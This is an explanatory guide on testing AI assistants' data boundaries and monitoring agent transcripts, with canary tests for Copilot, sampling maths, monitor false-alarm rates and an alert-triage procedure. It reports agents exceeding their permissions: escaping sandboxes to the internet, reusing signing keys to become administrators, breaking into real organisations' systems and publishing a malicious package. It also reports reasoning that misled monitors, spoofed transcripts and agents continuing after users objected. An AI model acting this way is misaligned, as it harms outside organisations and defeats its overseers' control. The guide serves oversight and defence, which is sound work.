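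The furniture company could run a fuller version every night. It would set up a test account with a labelled email in every type of folder, including the Inbox, Sent Items, Drafts, Archive, Deleted Items and a folder the user has created. Each email's body would contain a different random code for an invented delivery, so that the model couldn't guess the code and any code in an answer would identify its folder. A program would prompt Copilot Chat for each code, using the same wording and a new conversation each time, and search the answers for the codes. If the company had tested only the Inbox, it would probably have recorded a pass every night while the bug was active.

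The program also asks about an unlabelled email in the same folder, which Copilot should be able to answer. Without this comparison, an expired password or an outage would look like a working boundary, because Copilot would return no code in all three cases.

| Code from the labelled email | Code from the unlabelled email | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Withheld | Returned | Pass |
| Returned | Returned | Violation |
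| Withheld | Withheld | No result; repair the test |
| Returned | Withheld | Violation; repair the comparison too |

The third row needs its own alert. If the program records that result as a pass, the test can stay broken for months without anyone noticing.

The test account must have permission to open the labelled email. Otherwise Copilot withholds the code because the account lacks permission, and the test cannot show whether the label works. Bertram's *Stop Copilot Summarizing Confidential Files with Purview DLP* (2026) therefore uses a test user who can open both the blocked file and the comparison file. Bertram also records Copilot's answer before turning the rule on and repeats the same prompt afterwards. If Copilot could not find the file without the rule, its failure to find the file later is not evidence that the rule works.

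The team needs to define a pass precisely. According to Microsoft's documentation for an early version of the rule, Copilot may still list a blocked item among its sources but must not use its contents. The code should therefore be in the body of the email, not the subject line, or a permitted citation could count as a violation. Searching for the code is also safer than searching for the wording of a refusal. Redmond (2026), in *DLP for Copilot Adds Custom Access Messages*, describes the notice that Copilot shows when a policy has kept relevant content out of an answer. Under a change Microsoft announced in September 2026, companies can choose where the link in that notice leads, so a program that compares the whole notice with a stored copy could report a failure even though the boundary held.

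A test that uses only one kind of request can miss a fault. *Microsoft Extends DLP Policy for Copilot to Office Apps* (Microsoft 365 for IT Pros, 2025) describes a trial in Word in which Copilot refused to summarise a labelled document but still seemed able to answer questions about its content. The nightly test should include requests for both a summary and the code, worded the same way each time so that the team can compare results.

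The team should keep the test results, like the register of canaries, somewhere Copilot can't search. Otherwise Copilot may return the codes from them without reading the labelled emails. The team should also replace the codes regularly.

### How quickly repeated tests find a fault

A test may miss a fault. Melissa Ruzzi of the security company AppOmni, quoted by CPO Magazine, notes that language models can give different outputs for the same input. Copilot could therefore read a labelled email one night but leave the code out of its answer.

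Suppose that a test runs every T hours and has probability r of revealing a fault that is present. If the fault begins at a random moment between two tests, the next test is on average T/2 hours away. The average number of tests needed to reveal the fault is 1/r. The first of them comes after T/2 hours, and each of the other 1/r − 1 adds another T hours. The expected detection latency is therefore

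T/2 + T × (1/r − 1) = T × (1/r − 1/2).

If a daily test reveals the fault 80% of the time, the average time to detect it is 24 × (1.25 − 0.5) = 18 hours. If the test always revealed the fault, the average would be 12 hours.

The team can estimate r by turning the rule off in a test copy of the system and counting how often the test detects the change. If it does so in 16 of 20 runs, the estimate is 0.8, but with so few runs the true value could plausibly be from about 0.58 to 0.92. The expected latency would then be between 14 and 29 hours.

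Repeating the question within each test can help more than testing more often. If asking once reveals the fault only 30% of the time, a daily test takes 68 hours on average to detect it. Asking five independent times each night raises the chance of detection, r, to 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 0.83, and cuts the average to about 17 hours.

The formula depends on several assumptions:

- **The fault starts at a random time.** Updates often don't. If the supplier installs them at 1 a.m. and the test runs at midnight, the first test comes 23 hours later and the average rises from 18 hours to 29. With a test at 2 a.m. it falls to 7.
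- **The fault lasts until a test finds it.** A fault that lasts six hours has only a 25% chance of overlapping with a daily test, and a 20% chance of discovery when r is 0.8.
- **Each test has the same, independent chance of success.** Suppose instead that r is 0.8 because the test always finds four faults in five and can never find the fifth. The faults it finds take 12 hours on average, which looks better than 18, while the others continue indefinitely. An Inbox-only test of the Copilot bug would have been in this position, with r equal to zero.
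- **Someone responsible reads the result immediately.** If a person reads the results once a week, that adds three and a half days on average.

The third assumption is the least safe, because a test that repeats the same question in the same account tends to miss the same faults each time. The eighteen-hour estimate therefore applies only to the kinds of fault the test can detect.

### Networks, tools and withdrawn access

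The same method works for boundaries that have nothing to do with labels, with a harmless attempt and a comparison that should succeed.

| Boundary | Harmless attempt | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Network isolation | Contact a company-owned server on the internet from inside the sandbox | Contact the same server from an office computer, and a permitted internal server from the sandbox |
| Tool permission | Use the agent's login to cancel a test booking that the policy protects | Cancel a test booking that the policy lets the agent cancel |
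| Withdrawn access | Ask about a planted file from an account that has just lost access to it | Ask from an account that still has access |

A network test needs both comparisons, because a sandbox that isn't isolated can still look isolated if the outside server is down or the sandbox's own network software has crashed. The test should also try each route that data could take. OpenAI's agents reached the internet through the server that supplied software packages, so a test that tried only a direct connection could have passed throughout. Anthropic's models entered outside organisations' systems through an internet connection that no one had tested for beforehand.

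When an agent uses tools, the team has to test the model's behaviour separately from its permissions. If a tester asks the agent in plain words to cancel a protected booking and it declines, the tool might still have allowed the cancellation had the agent tried it. Another model, or the same one on another day, might not decline. A program should therefore also send the forbidden call directly, using the agent's login, and then check the booking itself, because a success or error message may be wrong. The plain-language request is still useful as a second test of whether the whole system protects the booking in normal use. Both attempts should appear in the logs, so the team can also use them to check whether the logs are complete.

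Withdrawing a person's access to a file may not take effect in the assistant right away, because its search index may hold its own copy of each file's permissions and update it only occasionally. Someone who leaves a project at noon may still get answers from the project's files that evening. The furniture company could give a test account access to a planted file, confirm that the assistant answers a question about it, withdraw the access, and ask again after five minutes, an hour and a day. The company has to decide in advance how long a delay it will accept, or it won't be able to tell whether an answer after an hour is a violation.

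One test conversation should stay open after access to the file ends. The assistant may already have the file's text in that conversation and keep using it, even if a new search would correctly return nothing.

### Changes that call for an extra test

A company should repeat the relevant tests whenever it edits a policy or label, rebuilds a search index, connects a new tool or data source, switches to another model, restores a system from a backup, or makes a repair. OpenAI's agents regained internet access soon after the company rebuilt its package server. Testing the server's isolation before resuming the evaluations would have been sensible, though testing only the agents' earlier route might have missed the new one.

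When a test passes soon after a change, the result may hold only for the account tested. Microsoft began deploying the Copilot fix on 3 February, and 17 days later the fix had reached most but not all of the affected systems. The team should run the test from several accounts and repeat it once the change has had time to roll out.

Suppliers can also change a boundary without the customer doing anything. Topedia's *Microsoft Purview DLP restrictions for Copilot will soon cover additional storage locations* (2026) explains that, until the spring of 2026, Copilot's block on labelled Word, Excel and PowerPoint files applied only to files in SharePoint and OneDrive, Microsoft's online stores, and not to those on an employee's laptop. Microsoft's *DLP policies will be able to block Copilot processing of sensitivity‑labeled files* (2026) announced that the block would extend to all locations from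 mid-April, with no policy changes needed. Topedia later moved the expected completion from May to June. The change strengthened the boundary, but a customer would have needed a nightly test to learn which day a laptop file became protected, because its own settings would not have shown this.

Microsoft at least announced that change, but a company won't hear about every update. Suppliers also don't announce the bugs they introduce, so extra tests can't replace the regular ones.

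### Test accounts and gaps in coverage

Test accounts often differ from real ones in ways that affect the result. Bertram notes that the web version of Copilot Chat in some subscriptions doesn't read the company's data. A test from an account with that version would reveal no codes, and only the comparison question would show that the test was worthless. Other differences are harder to notice. Real employees have old group memberships, shared mailboxes and years of email, and a fault may appear only with one of these. An administrator may also have exempted test accounts from a rule, or applied a stricter one to them.

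The company can make test accounts more like real ones by copying the licence, groups and policies of a real account from each main type of employee. It can also ask a few volunteers to keep test emails in their own mailboxes. Copilot is more likely to find the labelled email among 20 messages than among 40,000, so a small test mailbox is more likely than a real one to reveal a fault that affects both. The team should therefore not use the estimate of r from a test account as the catch rate for real mailboxes.

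Some failures occur even though every setting works. John (2026) explains in *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke* that Copilot is meant to show employees only what they have permission to see, but many have permission to see more than anyone intended. Common reasons are old group memberships and sites shared with the whole company. Michael Bargury of Zenity, a company that sells monitoring for AI agents, told John that Zenity had seen many cases of agents revealing information to employees who should not have had it. A test of the label rule can't detect this if nobody labelled the file. The furniture company could instead use an ordinary warehouse account to ask about salaries or planned redundancies, and have someone in HR review the answers. It has to base such tests on what it wants to prevent, because its settings already contain the mistake.

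A boundary that passes a test in one application may fail in another. Willing (2026), in *Microsoft Copilot Bug Exposes Confidential Emails, Risking CX Data Security*, quotes Microsoft's documentation that labelled content excluded from Copilot in some Office applications remains available to it in Teams and Copilot Chat. Bertram shows that the passage concerns one label setting, not labels in general. A company that relied on this setting and tested it only in Word would still have wrongly concluded that the content was unavailable to Copilot Chat.

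The number of tests needed to cover every combination grows quickly. Five folders, four applications, two kinds of request and three types of account make 120 combinations. If the company can run only 12 tests a night, it tests each combination every ten days, and a fault confined to one combination takes an average of 240 × 0.75 = 180 hours to find when r is 0.8. Broader faults take less time to find. A bug that affects two folders in one application, as Copilot's did, covers 12 of the 120 combinations. If the company spreads those 12 over the ten nights so that it tests at least one each night, the average falls to 18 hours or less.

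The team should record when it last tested each combination and which it has never tested. It should also list the gaps the supplier has announced. Copilot's email rule, for example, covers only messages sent on or after 1 January 2025, so a labelled email from 2024 is a poor test of whether the rule works. Such an email is still worth including as a separate test, with "returned" as the expected result, because employees may assume their older confidential emails are protected.

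## Reviewing transcripts for violations nobody reported

A scheduled test can find only the kinds of faults its designers thought of. To look for others, a team can do a retrospective review, searching stored traces for violations that people missed when they happened.

The main obstacle is the amount of reading. Three people examined the Hugging Face incident for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They spent six days at OpenAI, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, and the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages. At 20 seconds a message and eight hours a day, three people would need about 16 days just to read the messages. Most reviews therefore rely on a sample or have a model do the reading.

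### Anthropic's search of its own tests

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic began searching its own security tests on 23 July 2026. The search covered 141,006 runs in which Anthropic believed Claude could have reached the internet. By the next day, it had found three incidents, spanning six runs, in which Claude had broken into real organisations' systems. The earliest dated from April.

In each test, Claude had to break into a made-up organisation's computers and find a hidden piece of text. Its instructions stated that it had no internet access, but the test machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the tests. Neither company knew this until the review. The last row of the table shows a fourth incident, which Anthropic found in August.

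| Model | Runs | How it came to a real organisation | What it did there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Its made-up target had almost the same name as a real company | Took login details and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data; in one run it deleted a user's account |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Published a malicious software package in a public registry, hoping its made-up target would install it | 15 real systems installed the package; Claude used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database |
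| Internal research model | 1 | Could not reach its target, so it scanned about 9,000 others | Broke into one company's application, then stopped when it recognised that the company was real |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | Accidentally made its own target unreachable, then tried eight times to abandon the task | Gained administrator access to an outside machine and read one person's personal information |

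By 30 July Anthropic had reached two of the first three organisations, and neither had noticed anything. The software registry's security systems did remove Claude's package automatically after about an hour, but Anthropic learned of the package only from its own review.

Anthropic lists several measures that would have helped reveal the problem sooner. It could have checked every route to the internet before the tests began and monitored the logs in real time, and both companies could have reviewed transcripts or network logs more thoroughly. A network test of the routes would probably have required the fewest resources. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company had monitored some high-risk tests in real time but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

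Anthropic found the fourth incident by accident. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, it noticed a set that the July search had left out, although those runs also had internet access. One of them, from January, contained the break-in by the early version of Opus 4.6. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and tests unrelated to security. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and picked out 9.2 million transcripts for Claude to review. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* points out that almost no other developer could search on this scale.

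The July search had a weakness that other reviews could easily share. Claude got online because Anthropic was wrong about which tests had internet access, and Anthropic used the same mistaken belief to choose which runs to search. The January run was not among the 141,006 transcripts selected, so even a careful reading of them would have missed it. A team can reduce this risk by listing its runs from a source that doesn't depend on that belief, such as billing records for every model call.

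Anthropic also revised its explanation of the first three incidents. In July it accepted that Claude had mostly mistaken the real systems for part of a simulation, because Claude repeatedly wrote this in its reasoning. By September Anthropic thought Claude had interpreted the evidence in a way that let it continue, and the company regretted relying so heavily on what the model wrote. It had also been somewhat reassured by the research model's decision to stop, but when it reran that model many times from the same point, the model stopped only about 5% of the time. Reviewers can usually work out what an agent did within a day or two by reading its tool calls, but one transcript is weak evidence of why the agent did it or whether it would do the same again.

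METR has agreed to investigate all four incidents, with access to Anthropic's staff and to transcripts from outside the period when the incidents happened. The agreement runs for an initial eight weeks from September. No findings appear to be public as of early December 2026.

### How many transcripts to read

If a team reads a random share p of its runs, each violation has a probability p of landing in the sample. The chance that the sample includes at least one of six violations is

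1 − (1 − p)⁶.

Anthropic's July figures show how little a small sample would have found:

| Share read | Number of runs | Chance of including at least one of the six | Chance of including all three incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,410 | 6% | Practically zero |
| 10% | 14,101 | 47% | 0.3% |
| 39% | About 55,400 | 95% | 13% |

The values in the last column are so low because two of the incidents happened in a single run each. The team would have to read about 97% of the runs for a 95% chance of including all three incidents. Even the 39% sample would take one person more than four years of full-time work at ten minutes a run. Ten minutes is an optimistic estimate, because the runs in Anthropic's incidents lasted between 10 and 34 hours.

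The calculation assumes that reviewers read each transcript to the end and recognise every violation. In the Opus 4.7 run that Anthropic studied most closely, Claude attacked its intended target for about 1,800 actions before it found the real company, and the run ended at action 2,074. A reviewer who stopped halfway would have seen an ordinary exercise. If reviewers miss 30% of the violations they read, as people did with rare targets in the visual search experiments, the 95% chance falls to about 85%.

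Finding no violations in a sample still gives some information about how common they are. If a share q of all runs contain violations, the chance that a random sample of n runs contains none is about (1 − q)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when q is about 3/n. After n clean runs, the team can therefore be 95% confident that the true rate is below 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

If Anthropic had read 1,410 of the 141,006 runs and found no break-ins, the upper limit would have been 3 / 1,410, or about 0.2%. That is about 300 of the 141,006 runs, so the clean sample would have been compatible with anything from zero to about 300 break-ins. A manager who hears that a sample was clean should therefore ask for the upper limit as a number of runs.

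The rule assumes that the sample is random and is a small part of the whole. It is too cautious when the sample is a large part. It would require about 70,500 clean runs to rule out six violations among Anthropic's 141,006 runs, whereas the exact calculation requires about 55,400.

### Choosing transcripts by risk

A team can find more violations in the same reading time if it knows where they are likely. OpenAI reports that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the security test behind the Hugging Face incident. These unsolved tasks made up 22% of the total but 93% of those that agents discussed on their message board, so an unsolved task was more than 40 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one. Agents were also more likely to join the board when OpenAI let them work longer.

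Three of Anthropic's four incidents fit this pattern, with Claude turning to outside systems after it failed to reach its intended target. Long runs on tasks the agent cannot finish are therefore a sensible place to start reviewing, at least in security tests.

Direct evidence of a crossing is better still. Suppose a network log had shown that 2,000 of Anthropic's 141,006 runs contacted an outside address, including all six violations. A random sample of 1,410 of those 2,000 runs would have had a more than 99.9% chance of including at least one violation, compared with 6% for a random sample of the same size from the whole set.

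The disadvantage is that a run outside the chosen group has no chance of review. If agents could reach the internet by a route that the log did not cover, reviewers would never open the transcripts of runs that used it. The team should therefore spend part of its time on a random sample of the remaining transcripts.

The random part also makes it possible to estimate a total, provided that the team records how likely it was to pick each run. Say it reads half of the 2,000 suspicious runs and finds three violations, then reads 1% of the other 139,006 and finds one. Each violation in the first group stands for two and the one in the second stands for 100, so the estimate is

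3 / 0.5 + 1 / 0.01 = 106.

This figure is very uncertain because almost all of it comes from a single violation. But the team should still doubt its judgment of which runs are suspicious, because that violation was in a run it had not considered suspicious. If the team had read only the suspicious runs, it would have estimated six violations and probably felt confident in that estimate.

### When most alerts are false

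A monitor can read every transcript, which removes the sampling problem, but when violations are rare, most of its alerts can be false. A monitor with a catch rate of 100% and a false alarm rate of 0.1% would be much better than most of the detectors described so far. On Anthropic's 141,006 runs, it would flag the six violations and about 141 harmless runs, so only about 4% of its alerts would be real.

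In general, if a share π of runs contain violations, and H and F are the catch rate and false alarm rate, the share of alerts that are real is

πH / (πH + (1 − π)F).

When violations are this rare, the false alarm rate matters far more than the catch rate. If the monitor caught only half of the violations, the share of alerts that were real violations would fall from 4% to 2%. If its false alarm rate fell to 0.01%, that share would rise to about 30%.

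People could check all 147 alerts in 49 hours, at 20 minutes each, which is reasonable for a single search. On 481 million transcripts, the same monitor would produce about 481,000 false alarms, which would take one person 80 years to check. Anthropic reduced this work by adding a cheaper first scan, which removed 98% of the transcripts and left 9.2 million for Claude to read. Even then, Claude could wrongly flag only about one harmless transcript in 65,000 if people were to check no more than 141 false alarms.

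Each stage can also miss violations. If the first catches 95% and the second catches 90% of what it receives, together they catch about 86%. A filter can miss violations it wasn't designed to find. Anthropic's filter looked for internet access, so it could have removed a case like the furniture company's lease, which involved no outside contact.

A false alarm rate is hard to interpret unless the team knows whether it is measured per action or per run. If the rate is 0.1% per action, a harmless run of 2,000 actions has a 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 86% chance of at least one false alarm, assuming errors are independent. A monitor that seems excellent when tested on single actions may therefore flag most long, harmless runs.

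Judging a whole run at once avoids this multiplication and can reveal a violation that no single step makes obvious. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks exposed new kinds of failure that tests before deployment had missed. OpenAI paused access and added monitoring of whole runs before restoring some access.

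A correct alert doesn't help if reviewers dismiss it. Anthropic found that reviewers had sometimes rejected correct flags on faulty training environments as false positives, so the environments stayed in use longer than they should have. Those flags concerned training tasks, not break-ins, but reviewers face the same temptation when 96% of alerts are false, because dismissing an alert without much thought will usually be right.

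Flag counts can be useful even when their accuracy is uncertain. Anthropic, which used models to classify much of its evidence, has more confidence in comparisons between conditions than in absolute rates, because a grader that flags too much will tend to do so in both conditions. OpenAI made a similar comparison when it reviewed the models' reasoning in past training runs. During one run, serious cases of unauthorised communication between agents, such as sharing data they should not have shared, rose sharply while the overall rate stayed fairly flat, so tracking only the total would have missed the change.

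### How much activity monitors cover

Before the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI already ran a large programme to monitor the coding agents its staff used. It reported that a language model, at the time GPT-5.4 Thinking, read 99.9% of the agents' traffic, including their reasoning and tool calls. More serious cases went to people for review within 30 minutes. The monitor found agents that worked around restrictions or tried to upload files to the public internet.

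The 99.9% figure covers only internal coding. OpenAI's monitoring had concentrated on that work and not on research, such as the tests behind the Hugging Face incident. The missing 0.1% of coding work came mainly from unusual or local set-ups, where the normal controls might also be weaker, so it was not a random sample.

OpenAI currently aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after its monitors flag concerning activity, so this goal does not cover violations the monitors miss.

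OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to training and evaluation. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that the monitoring now covers all training and tests in which models at the level of GPT-5.6 Sol or above can use tools, and every use of OpenAI's newer model, Astra. OpenAI says the monitors use roughly 20% as much computing power as the models they monitor. Monitoring a random fifth of the runs would cut this to about 4%, but an incident confined to one run would then have an 80% chance of being missed.

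A company may also think it is monitoring traffic when it isn't. Anthropic uses classifiers, programs that check conversations for dangerous requests, including requests for help with biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that, between May 2025 and April 2026, a setting meant for internal use switched off both blocking and logging on the platforms where contractors rated Anthropic's models. No flagged conversation reached a reviewer, though about 50,000 people had access and produced some 133 million exchanges. These classifiers were meant to catch dangerous requests from people, but the same mistake could hide boundary violations by an agent.

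The team can check whether its monitor missed any runs by comparing the number the monitor read with the number on the bill for model use. It also needs to keep the raw transcripts. The Next Web reports that nobody could later find the flagged conversations without going back to those transcripts.

Outsiders know little about how much agent activity escapes review across the industry. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, including how each company monitored them. METR concluded that the agents could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment" (a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission), but could not have made it highly robust. This implies gaps in oversight, although METR's summary doesn't give the percentage of activity that went unreviewed.

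METR's report documents 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. This figure counts only known cases, so it can't show how common such behaviour is. METR acknowledges in the report that it let the companies withdraw without public notice and redact information. It now wants developers to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers lead or review the investigation of the worst ones.

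### What a test on a past incident can prove

OpenAI claims that its present monitoring would have paged staff more than a day before the Hugging Face break-in, presumably based on running the monitors on stored transcripts. Such a test can show that a particular version of a monitor flags a particular run, and at which step. It can't show how many harmless runs that version would flag, or whether it would catch a different violation. It also can't show that staff would have acted, since they let the run continue after the alert on 27 June.

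The test would be stronger if a developer fixed the monitor's settings before testing it on incidents that had played no part in its design. The developer should also run the same version on ordinary transcripts, so that readers can compare the catch rate with the false alarm rate.

Anthropic's published tests come closer to this because several of the monitors were not built for this kind of incident. The offline monitor, which reads transcripts afterwards, mainly looks for sabotage. Auto mode checks risky actions in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, before they run. The cyber classifiers block customers' requests for help with hacking.

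| Monitor | Mythos 5 run | Opus 4.7 run | Research model run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline monitor, with the model's reasoning | About 1% of actions flagged | About 50% during the attack | Incident flagged |
| Offline monitor, without the reasoning | About 50% | Not reported | Probably missed |
| Auto mode | 66% | 55% | 7% |
| Cyber classifiers | Over 40% of turns | Over 40% of turns | Over 40% of turns |

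The classifiers' row in the table looks best but is the least informative. The classifiers caught all three incidents, but a monitor that flagged every transcript would have done the same. They also flagged many steps before Claude had reached the internet, because a hacking exercise looks like hacking. Anthropic doesn't use them in its security tests for that reason.

Mythos 5 kept writing that its surroundings were simulated, which led the monitor to classify the attack as harmless. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the instructions, tool calls and results, the monitor flagged about half of the actions. In the research model's run, by contrast, the monitor detected the harm only because the model had noticed and described it.

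OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) argues that monitoring a model's reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring only its actions and outputs, and the research model's run is an example. But reasoning can mislead a monitor, whether it is insincere or sincere but wrong. A team can apply the monitor to each run twice, once with the reasoning and once without, and review the run if either check flags it. This takes more compute and could nearly double the false alarms, but on Anthropic's evidence it would probably have caught both runs.

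One percent of the roughly 1,900 actions in the Mythos 5 run is about 19 flags, but Anthropic judged that its monitor would probably have missed the incident. The monitor might have caught it if a single flag were enough to send a run to a person, but so many harmless runs would also have a flag or two that reviewers could not check them all. A developer that publishes a result like this should say how many flags trigger an alert.

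Anthropic also reports that a new monitor, which blocks actions before they happen, reliably catches the behaviour in these incidents. Anthropic built the monitor after the incidents, so this result has the same weakness as OpenAI's claim.

### Estimating what everyone missed

Two detectors that search the same traces can give a rough idea of how many violations both have missed. Say one finds 20 and the other 15, and 10 appear on both lists. The second detector found 10 of the first one's 20, so it seems to catch about half of all violations. If its own 15 are half of the total, there are 30. In general, for lists of n₁ and n₂ cases with m in common, the estimated total is

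n₁ × n₂ / m = 20 × 15 / 10 = 30.

Together, the two lists contain 20 + 15 − 10 = 25 different violations, so about 5 remain unseen. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way, by marking the fish in one catch and counting how many marked fish are in the next.

With numbers this small, the estimate can change a lot. If the lists had only 8 cases in common, the estimated total would be 37 or 38, with about 10 unseen. People also have to confirm every case before calculating the estimate. If five of the first detector's 20 cases were false alarms that the second correctly did not flag, each list would have 15 real cases and the estimate would fall to about 22.

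The method assumes that a violation missed by one detector is no harder than any other for the second to find. This is rarely true, because some violations are harder for everyone. Imagine 40 violations, of which 20 are obvious and 20 are subtle. Each detector independently catches 90% of the obvious ones and 10% of the subtle ones. Each finds 20, and on average about 16.4 appear on both lists. The estimate is then

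20 × 20 / 16.4 ≈ 24.

The two detectors have found between 23 and 24 different violations and missed about 16. Their findings overlap heavily because both detectors find the obvious cases. The team would take this overlap as proof that both are thorough and conclude that it had missed at most one violation.

Violations that neither detector can find make the estimate less accurate. If another 20 violations left no evidence in the traces, neither list would change and the estimate would still be 24.

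OpenAI's coding monitor flagged everything that employees had reported independently, as well as other cases. With this complete overlap, the formula gives an estimate of no unseen violations. That estimate may be too low, because employees tend to report conspicuous behaviour, which a monitor is also likely to notice. Anthropic's wide search found the same four incidents as its earlier reviews, so the formula would again give an estimate of zero. But the wide search and the earlier reviews both relied on AI models to judge transcripts, and the people who designed the wide search already knew what the earlier reviews had found.

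Using a second model as the second detector may therefore add less than it seems to, especially if both models come from the same developer and had similar training. OpenAI has reviewed runs with several monitors, including older models, which should help if the older models make different mistakes.

It is better if the two lists of violations come from detectors that use different kinds of evidence. One list could come from a monitor that reads transcripts, and the other from network logs, the document store's audit log or complaints from outside organisations. Agents may also alter what reviewers see. METR found that 7% of the transcripts it examined were spoofed, according to noze, although OpenAI observed no attempt that changed the logs its monitors read.

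Very different detectors can make the estimate too high. A monitor that reads only reasoning and one that reads only actions might each catch what the other misses, and the formula gives a higher total when their lists have fewer cases in common. A team that knows how its detectors work can often guess whether the estimate is too high or too low. If both detectors read the same transcripts in much the same way, the team should treat 30 as a minimum.

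The team can also measure the catch rate directly by adding copies of known violations, with the details changed, to the transcripts under review. If reviewers flag 16 of 20 copies, their catch rate is about 80%. Finding 24 real violations would then suggest that the transcripts contain about 30. The copies also make violations less rare, which may help reviewers stay alert. The catch rate for unfamiliar violations is probably lower.

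## Deciding on an alert, stopping the system and telling those affected

Even when a monitor flags a violation within a minute, the violation can continue for weeks. To end it, someone has to recognise what the alert shows, know that the decision to stop the system is theirs, and have the means to stop it. The lawyer at the furniture company misread the evidence. At OpenAI on 27 June, responders understood the evidence, but the on-call staff let the run continue.

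Whoever stops the system needs a method that works without the agent's cooperation. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* examined 42 incidents in which people failed to intervene successfully with less autonomous agents. In 25 of them, the agent continued its error or made it worse after the user objected. Typing "stop" into the chat is therefore unreliable, and the person on call should be able to end the process and cancel the agent's logins.

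Ending one run may not be enough either. On 19 July, agents in a separate OpenAI test found signing keys that earlier agents had left in the package server's storage, and used them to become administrators again. According to OpenAI, responders then disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. By 23 July, staff had reported shutting down all work that used the research model's family, but on 29 July they found one more version and shut it down. Before the first alert, a company should list everywhere a system runs and every login it holds.

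### A triage procedure

Triage means sorting alerts by urgency. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), from a security advisory firm, recommends deciding in advance when unexpected agent behaviour becomes an incident, and what staff will do about it. The furniture company could use four levels:

| Level | Example | Time limit | Default when the limit passes |
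|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The assistant requests a legal letter and the document store refuses | Three working days | The assistant keeps running, and the alert goes to a monthly review |
| 2 | The assistant reads a letter, but the text stays inside the company | Four hours | Software withdraws the assistant's access to the folder |
| 3 | The text leaves the company, or an agent works around a block | 30 minutes, at any hour | Software pauses the system |
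| 4 | An agent is inside another organisation's system, or is deleting records | None | Software pauses the agent at once, and people investigate afterwards |

The default applies when nobody answers or two people disagree. If nobody can tell whether the text has left the company, the alert belongs at level 3. Fifty refused requests in an hour should also rank above level 1, because the agent may be looking for a way around the refusal.

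The person on call then works through five steps:

1. **Accept the alert by name.** If nobody accepts it within ten minutes, the software calls a deputy. The time limit runs from the alert, so a slow acceptance doesn't extend it.
2. **Save the evidence before repairing anything.** This includes the trace, the document store's audit log, the alert itself, and the versions of the model, instructions, search index and permissions in use at the time.
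3. **Compare the facts with the boundary.** For a file, the question is whether the policy closed it to the assistant and whether the assistant received it. Whether any harm followed affects the level, but not whether the alert is true.
4. **Decide before the limit, and write down the reason.** A later reviewer can then see whether staff dismissed the alert on evidence or out of habit.
5. **Test before restarting.** The team repeats the boundary test and watches the same resource more closely for several weeks.

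OpenAI's experience supports the second step. Staff preserved the files that agents had stored on an outside service before removing them from public view. Those files held the credentials that linked the agents to the Hugging Face break-in. If staff had deleted the files instead, they might have made the connection later or not at all.

The fifth step addresses a criticism by Jake Williams, an IANS faculty member. Williams called it negligence that OpenAI's security team knew agents were exploiting the package server but did not add enough monitoring to detect the next attempt.

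### OpenAI's rules after July 2026

OpenAI has since set its own time limits. It uses a monitor to read models' reasoning, and aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes when the monitor flags concerning activity. The most serious alerts, such as those for a breach of a critical security boundary, page someone at any hour. The people paged may end the experiment. If they cannot show conclusively within another 30 minutes that the flag is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

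In June, staff could let a run continue because they saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, they would have needed proof that the alert was false, which they could not have had because the agents had crossed a boundary. But staff could still get around the rule by treating "it's only a security test" as proof of a false alarm. A company that copies the rule should treat an alert as true whenever the agent crossed the boundary, even if the crossing has an innocent explanation.

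The rule could have saved several hours on 19 July, when responders took from 12:03 to 17:37 to begin stopping the runs. With an immediate page followed by a 30-minute limit, the runs would have been paused by 12:33, or by 13:03 if the notice had also taken 30 minutes.

This comparison assumes that the rule would have applied. OpenAI describes the 30-minute pause for monitors that read reasoning, but a cybersecurity tool produced the alerts of 27 June and 19 July. The company is developing severity levels that would also cover security signals. It is still building software to end a test when nobody answers a page, so for now a person has to end it. To judge these rules, an outsider would need to know from OpenAI what share of grave alerts led to a decision within the limit, because a target doesn't show how staff perform.

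### What wrongful stops and false alarms cost

Pausing after every alert would be safe but expensive. Let p be the probability that an alert is real, L the extra harm if a real violation continues while people investigate, and S the cost of pausing a harmless run. Pausing first costs less on average when

p × L > (1 − p) × S, or p > S / (S + L).

Suppose an hour's pause costs the furniture company £500 in lost work and another hour of a real leak would cost £10,000. The company should pause first if the alert has more than a 4.8% chance of being real. If only 4% of the monitor's alerts are real, it should investigate before pausing. If the leak would cost £50,000, the threshold falls to 1%, so the company should pause first.

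The harm from a wrongful stop depends on how easily work can resume. OpenAI sells customers a monitor that can stop an agent's conversation, but OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* explains that there is no general way to resume one afterwards. If the monitor wrongly stops an agent late in a long task, the customer could therefore lose most of the work. A company building its own pause should save the agent's state so that the run can continue if it is cleared.

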